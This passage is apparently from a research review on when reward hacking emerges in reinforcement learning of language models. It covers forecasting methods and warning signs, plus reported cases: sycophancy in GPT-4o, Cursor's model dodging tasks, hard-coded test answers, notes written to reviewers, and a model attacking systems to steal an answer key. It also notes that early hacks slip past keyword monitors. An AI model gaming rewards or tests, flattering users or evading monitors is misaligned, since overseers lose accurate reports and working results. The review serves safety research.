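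They also used SimHack to choose four prompt orderings designed to delay hacking. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings: random, easy prompts first, hack-prone prompts first, and hack-prone prompts last. The share of correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Because the baseline average includes the easy-first ordering, the delay relative to random order alone may be smaller. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

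The learned weights also help identify which prompts spread hacking to other prompts. For the prompt with the strongest effect, a typical hack returned the right answers for three specific inputs and zero for everything else. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, such hard-coding was initially much rarer than genuine but incorrect algorithms, but it eventually dominated training. This is probably because hard-coding works on any exercise with visible examples, whereas an incorrect algorithm that happens to pass one exercise doesn't help with the next.

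### When starting frequency predicts onset

Starting frequency predicted speed in Prime Intellect's experiment because the model, task and recipe stayed the same while the rewarded word changed. Deng and colleagues compared initial policies of two model sizes, which differed in their hacking rates and are also likely to differ in how many exercises they can solve and in how readily a hack on one exercise spreads to others.

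Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran a controlled comparison using flaws that AI judges already had. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems while another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the initial policy matched any of the 14 known patterns, and runs that started at these natural rates showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the fine-tuning data. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the amounts, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the data for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

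A pattern's *exposure*, calculated before training, is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers in regular evaluations rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next evaluation. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest starting frequency in only two.

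The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The policy-gradient equation suggests a similar rule. While a pattern is rare, its probability p grows at a rate of about p²A, where A is its normalised advantage. If A stays constant, the time to reach a given share is about 1/(p₀A), where p₀ is the starting frequency. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, the delay grew more slowly than this as starting frequency fell, possibly because normalisation gave rarer words larger advantages.

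Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with high exposure did not become more frequent. The judge already accepted most answers to these easier problems, so an accepted exploit had less than half the advantage it had on hard ones. Exposure also failed to predict what happened after the first pattern took hold. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. The theory describes a similar change, in which a higher-scoring output eventually overtakes a common mediocre one.

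Moya and colleagues found that the starting share of hacks among accepted outputs also matters in a small neural policy. When half of the accepted outputs were hacks at the start, correctness fell throughout training while acceptance rose. When a tenth were hacks, correctness and acceptance both kept rising.

Starting frequency therefore seems to be a cause of early hacking, but the average hacking rate leaves out much of what determines how fast hacking grows. Suppose two policies both hack in 1% of rollouts. One hacks 1% of the time on every prompt, while the other hacks 10% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Because growth on each prompt depends on p², the square of the hacking probability on that prompt, the second policy's overall hacking rate initially rises ten times as fast if the advantage is the same.

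Models also differ in how much learning some exploits leads them to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on one set of coding exploits and tested them on others. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suggests that this difference may explain why Qwen models had been so slow to learn hacking in its reinforcement learning runs.

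To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary starting frequency and recipe independently in the same coding task. They could fine-tune one model into several initial policies that hack at different rates but solve the same exercises equally often, then train each policy under several recipes, with enough random seeds to average out chance. If the policies that hacked more often reached onset sooner under every recipe, other differences between the policies used by Deng and colleagues would explain their result. If the order changed from one recipe to another, starting frequency would be an unreliable predictor even under controlled conditions.

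### Estimating the probability of rare exploits

Forecasting from an exploit's starting frequency requires estimating that frequency. If an exploit occurs once in a million rollouts, it will almost certainly not appear in the 1,024 rollouts per prompt that Deng and colleagues sampled. SimHack then uses a small positive value as the estimate.

EleutherAI tried to measure such rates with *importance sampling*. The method samples from a second distribution in which exploits are more common, and corrects each result for how much less likely it was under the original model. Here, the second distribution supplies the opening words of the model's reasoning, and the model completes the rest. If p(y) is the probability that the model would write opening y by itself, and q(y) is the probability under the second distribution, the exploit rate is

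$$\Pr(\text{exploit}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{exploit}]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose one opening appears in 10% of the samples from q, but the model itself would write it only once in 100,000 attempts. If half of the answers that follow it are exploits, this opening contributes 5 in a million to the estimated rate.

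To find suitable openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. The copy could still write out reasoning when asked, which now tended to lead to exploits but was still fairly natural for the original model. EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B as it learned to exploit coding tests through supervised fine-tuning. The table compares some of the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

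| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Early in training, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. They fell between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose, and they later exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The formula is correct on average, but a few openings with very large weights can account for most of that average, and a limited sample usually misses them.

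Another problem was that the openings contained reasoning about exploits, while early exploits mostly followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. A monitor that searches for such words could therefore miss much of the earliest hacking.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether a type of exploit would ever exceed 10% of answers, and it correctly classified all 16 cases. But eight of the ten cases that stayed at or below 10% came from models that EleutherAI had never trained to exploit anything. The test therefore mostly shows that the method can distinguish those models from one trained on exploits, which is much easier than predicting the course of a single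 reinforcement learning run.

### Warning signs during training

Other researchers look for changes in what a model can recognise before it begins to hack often. Beigi and colleagues track an ability they call *proxy reward internalization*, which consists of judging whether a solution solves the task, predicting whether an incomplete test would accept it, and explaining how it could pass without being correct.

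Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems with three available exploits. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked it one question about each of three abilities. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score is the share of hacked solutions for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict acceptance at step 47, and its ability to explain exploits at step 103. The overall score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

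The score also helped predict how severe hacking would become. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a low score reached 5% after another 20 steps, while those with a high score reached 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached 25%. This comparison accounts for the current hacking rate but not the training step. High scores tend to occur later in training, so the step number might predict some of the difference.

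The warning also came after real performance had begun to decline. In this run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked near step 100, so a developer who waited for the overall score to reach 0.35 would have trained past the best point. The question about exploits gave a signal slightly earlier, close to the peak.

Beigi and colleagues also showed why a low hacking rate can be misleading. They trained a policy that hacked 40% of the time on the complete tests. The hacking rate fell to 3%, but the overall score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. The remaining 3% of hacks may account for part of this difference, but the model could also still recognise the exploits.

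The score is less reliable for comparing models. In separate runs, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppresses hacking without removing a model's ability to recognise exploits.

They also found signs of the three abilities in the model's internal activations a few steps before the abilities appeared in its answers. But to find these patterns, they used labels from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had already taken over. A developer would need such labels from an earlier run to use this method as a warning.

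Prime Intellect also tracked a simpler statistic, how much the hidden reward varied within each group of rollouts, but it was not a useful early warning. The variation peaked within two steps of the point at which half the answers contained the rewarded word. This is mathematically expected, because a yes-or-no feature varies most when it is present half the time.

Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. Over six runs with biases deliberately planted in the judge, the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each response separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent does better because it compares early and late outputs, so it is more useful for diagnosing hacking after it has begun than for predicting it.

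### Small models and known exploits

Almost all of these forecasts concern coding or mathematics, where researchers can check an answer and list the exploits in advance. SimHack also needs completed runs on the same prompts, because it has a separate weight for each prompt. A developer with new prompts, or with an exploit that the detector doesn't recognise, would have no data to fit it to.

The reinforcement learning runs mostly used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and model size can affect whether hacking appears. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may also find exploits outside the known patterns.

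Forecasting flattery or excessive length in RLHF would be harder still, because neither has an obvious threshold at which it becomes a hack.

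## Observations from the training of deployed models

Developers of commercial models have described several cases in which training amplified an unwanted behaviour. Many of these behaviours exaggerate something the model probably did already, such as agreeing with the user or adding caveats. Theory suggests that such hacks can spread early. But developers rarely publish how common a behaviour was before training or when it spread, so these cases are weaker evidence about timing than the experiments with small models.

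### Flattery in GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed a change in the mix of rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

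Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still do harm in combination. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the ratings have 30% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.1. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Several small changes can therefore reverse which answer training favours, even if none of them would do so alone.

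OpenAI did not publish how often the model flattered users before the update, but we can infer that it already had some tendency to do so, since otherwise the primary signal would have had nothing to hold in check. OpenAI staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, adds that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. If flattery was already common, training could have amplified it from the start, without the model first having to discover it. This timing is a guess, because neither account includes measurements taken during training.

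The tests before release would not have revealed the timing either. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The trial with a small number of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so it probably shared the reward's bias, much as a gold reward model can share a proxy's errors. By those ratings, a more flattering model would have looked better at any point in training.

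### Habits that spread to other prompts and models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a mostly harmless habit, its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality, whose prompt called for playful language. In 76.2% of datasets, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. This percentage measures how consistent the bias was across datasets, not how large it was.

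The habit was most common where the prompt encouraged it. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other answers. These figures come from deployed models, so they don't measure how common the habit was before training.

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. We would expect this if training raised the logit for the habit by the same amount on every prompt. An increase of 1 takes a habit from 1% of answers to 2.7%, or from 0.01% to 0.027%. A habit can therefore spread to prompts where it isn't rewarded, although it stays rare there if it started rare.

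A habit can also pass to the next model. Developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. Training one model can thus raise a habit's starting frequency in another. Similarly, in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a 1.2% share of cheating examples primed several models to hack. A hack might then dominate early in the second model's training because most of the increase in its frequency happened during the first model's training.

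### Hacks that avoid a low score

Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its Composer model partly on live use, turning users' reactions into rewards. It can release an updated model every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two hacks that arose because the reward didn't penalise the model for avoiding a task.

In the first case, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. In the second case, the model put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because Cursor could not penalise code that the model had not written.

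Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, attempting it earns −0.4 on average, so asking a question scores better. If it succeeds 80% of the time, an attempt earns 0.6 on average. To spread, a hack therefore only has to score higher than the model can expect from an honest attempt.

The broken calls are harder to explain, because training cannot directly reinforce an example it never uses. They may have become more common because updates that made failed attempts less likely left more probability for everything else, including broken calls.

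Faulty calls and clarifying questions are ordinary behaviour for a coding model, so neither hack was likely to be very rare at first. However, Jackson and colleagues don't report how common either hack was at the start or how long it took to spread. They corrected the first hack by counting faulty calls as failures. They caught the clarifying questions through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the model's rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

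They also argue that reward hacks are less likely to succeed when real users judge the results, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. This is plausible for code, which has to run, but less reassuring for conversation, since user ratings probably helped cause the problem in the GPT-4o case.

### New skills and new tasks

Some hacks are too difficult for the initial policy. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a codebase. As the model became more capable, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds. It once worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function signature, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. If the model could not do these things at the start, such hacks could not have dominated early.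 Cursor also chose and created harder tasks as training went on, which may have favored the hacks by keeping honest solutions from becoming too reliable.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, which combine tasks with the means of scoring them, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to review each one. Reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them.

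In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after repairs. Some flaws still escape detection, and human reviewers have wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings.

The 10% figure counts environments instead of rollouts and includes faults unrelated to hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the model hacked. But broken tasks can encourage hacking. Anthropic has found that environments which allow cheating, or which a model cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. This fits the experiments in which hacks spread faster when honest attempts usually failed.

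Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, but the hacking may have begun much earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint at which the model had not yet learned this behaviour. The behaviour therefore became noticeable within about three days, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those days came near the start of the run.

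### Giving models knowledge of exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models information about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents used in earlier training. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to reward hack also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Because the researchers supplied the information, the study can't establish how soon a model would have found the exploits by itself.

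In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and public programming problems. They consider the setup realistic because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary pretraining data. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

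In the first version, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. In the second, the prompts didn't mention the exploits, and the models instead trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about them. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When a configuration error combined the documents with the prompts, all four models learned to hack.

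The documents had only a small effect before reinforcement learning. Models trained on them mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But they very rarely used the exploits without a description in the prompt, and the original models never did. A very low starting frequency was apparently enough for the Olmo models to learn hacking.

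The GPT-OSS results are harder to interpret. Unlike the Olmo models, the GPT-OSS models started from released versions that OpenAI had already post-trained, which may explain the difference. Descriptions of exploits may also have less effect than demonstrations, since the smaller GPT-OSS model readily used exploits in EleutherAI's experiments after fine-tuning on examples of them. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack could either increase or decrease it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

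In the replication, Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each with a different instruction about hacking. It learned to hack in every run, soonest when the prompt asked it to hack. Changing the prompt changes the initial policy while keeping the same network, so this is close to a direct test of whether more frequent hacking at the start makes a model learn it sooner. However, each prompt had only one run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Prime Intellect's results also show that telling a model not to use a hack can make it learn the hack sooner. In a separate comparison, a lower KL penalty led to faster hacking, as theory predicts.

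The replication can't show how often hacking would begin in an ordinary training run. Golechha and colleagues removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first attempt, which probably left fewer honest solutions to compete with the hacks. They also changed the setup and the training data before they obtained consistent hacking. In some long runs, the reward later collapsed to near zero and the model learned to hack a second time, so hacking may begin more than once in a run.

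### Missing starting rates and comparisons

Developers rarely report the starting rate of a behaviour, even for behaviours other than hacking. OpenAI's work on its o3 model is one exception. Over part of o3's training, the rate at which it explicitly recognised alignment tests as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, while successful reward hacking stayed very low.

Starting rates can also be hard to measure, even for a developer with full access to a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this by having it answer messages from earlier conversations. They predicted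 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in actual use was 35.2.

They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real settings. A developer could make the same mistake by sampling an initial policy outside its real training environment.

Developers also choose which cases to disclose. They have reason to explain a failure that users noticed, but little reason to write about an uneventful run, so disclosed cases probably make hacking look more common than it is. The same cases may make early hacking look less common than it is, because if a hack took over on the first day of training, a developer could fix the reward and start again without publishing anything.

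After several Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It found instances during reinforcement learning, but their rate did not increase over training. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its environments did not directly reward biased reasoning. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a behaviour more common once it is present in the policy.

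Cursor changed its reward and Anthropic rolled back its training run, so we don't know whether the reward hacks in either case would have come to dominate, or how long that would have taken.

None of these production runs has a counterpart that used the same rewards but started from a different initial policy. In a related comparison at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to hack and, in simulated security tests, attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. Its starting checkpoint never carried out such attacks. This is good evidence that training on those environments changed the model's behaviour. But the experiment used only one starting checkpoint, so it can't show whether a model less inclined to hack at first would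 have learned to hack more slowly, or not at all.
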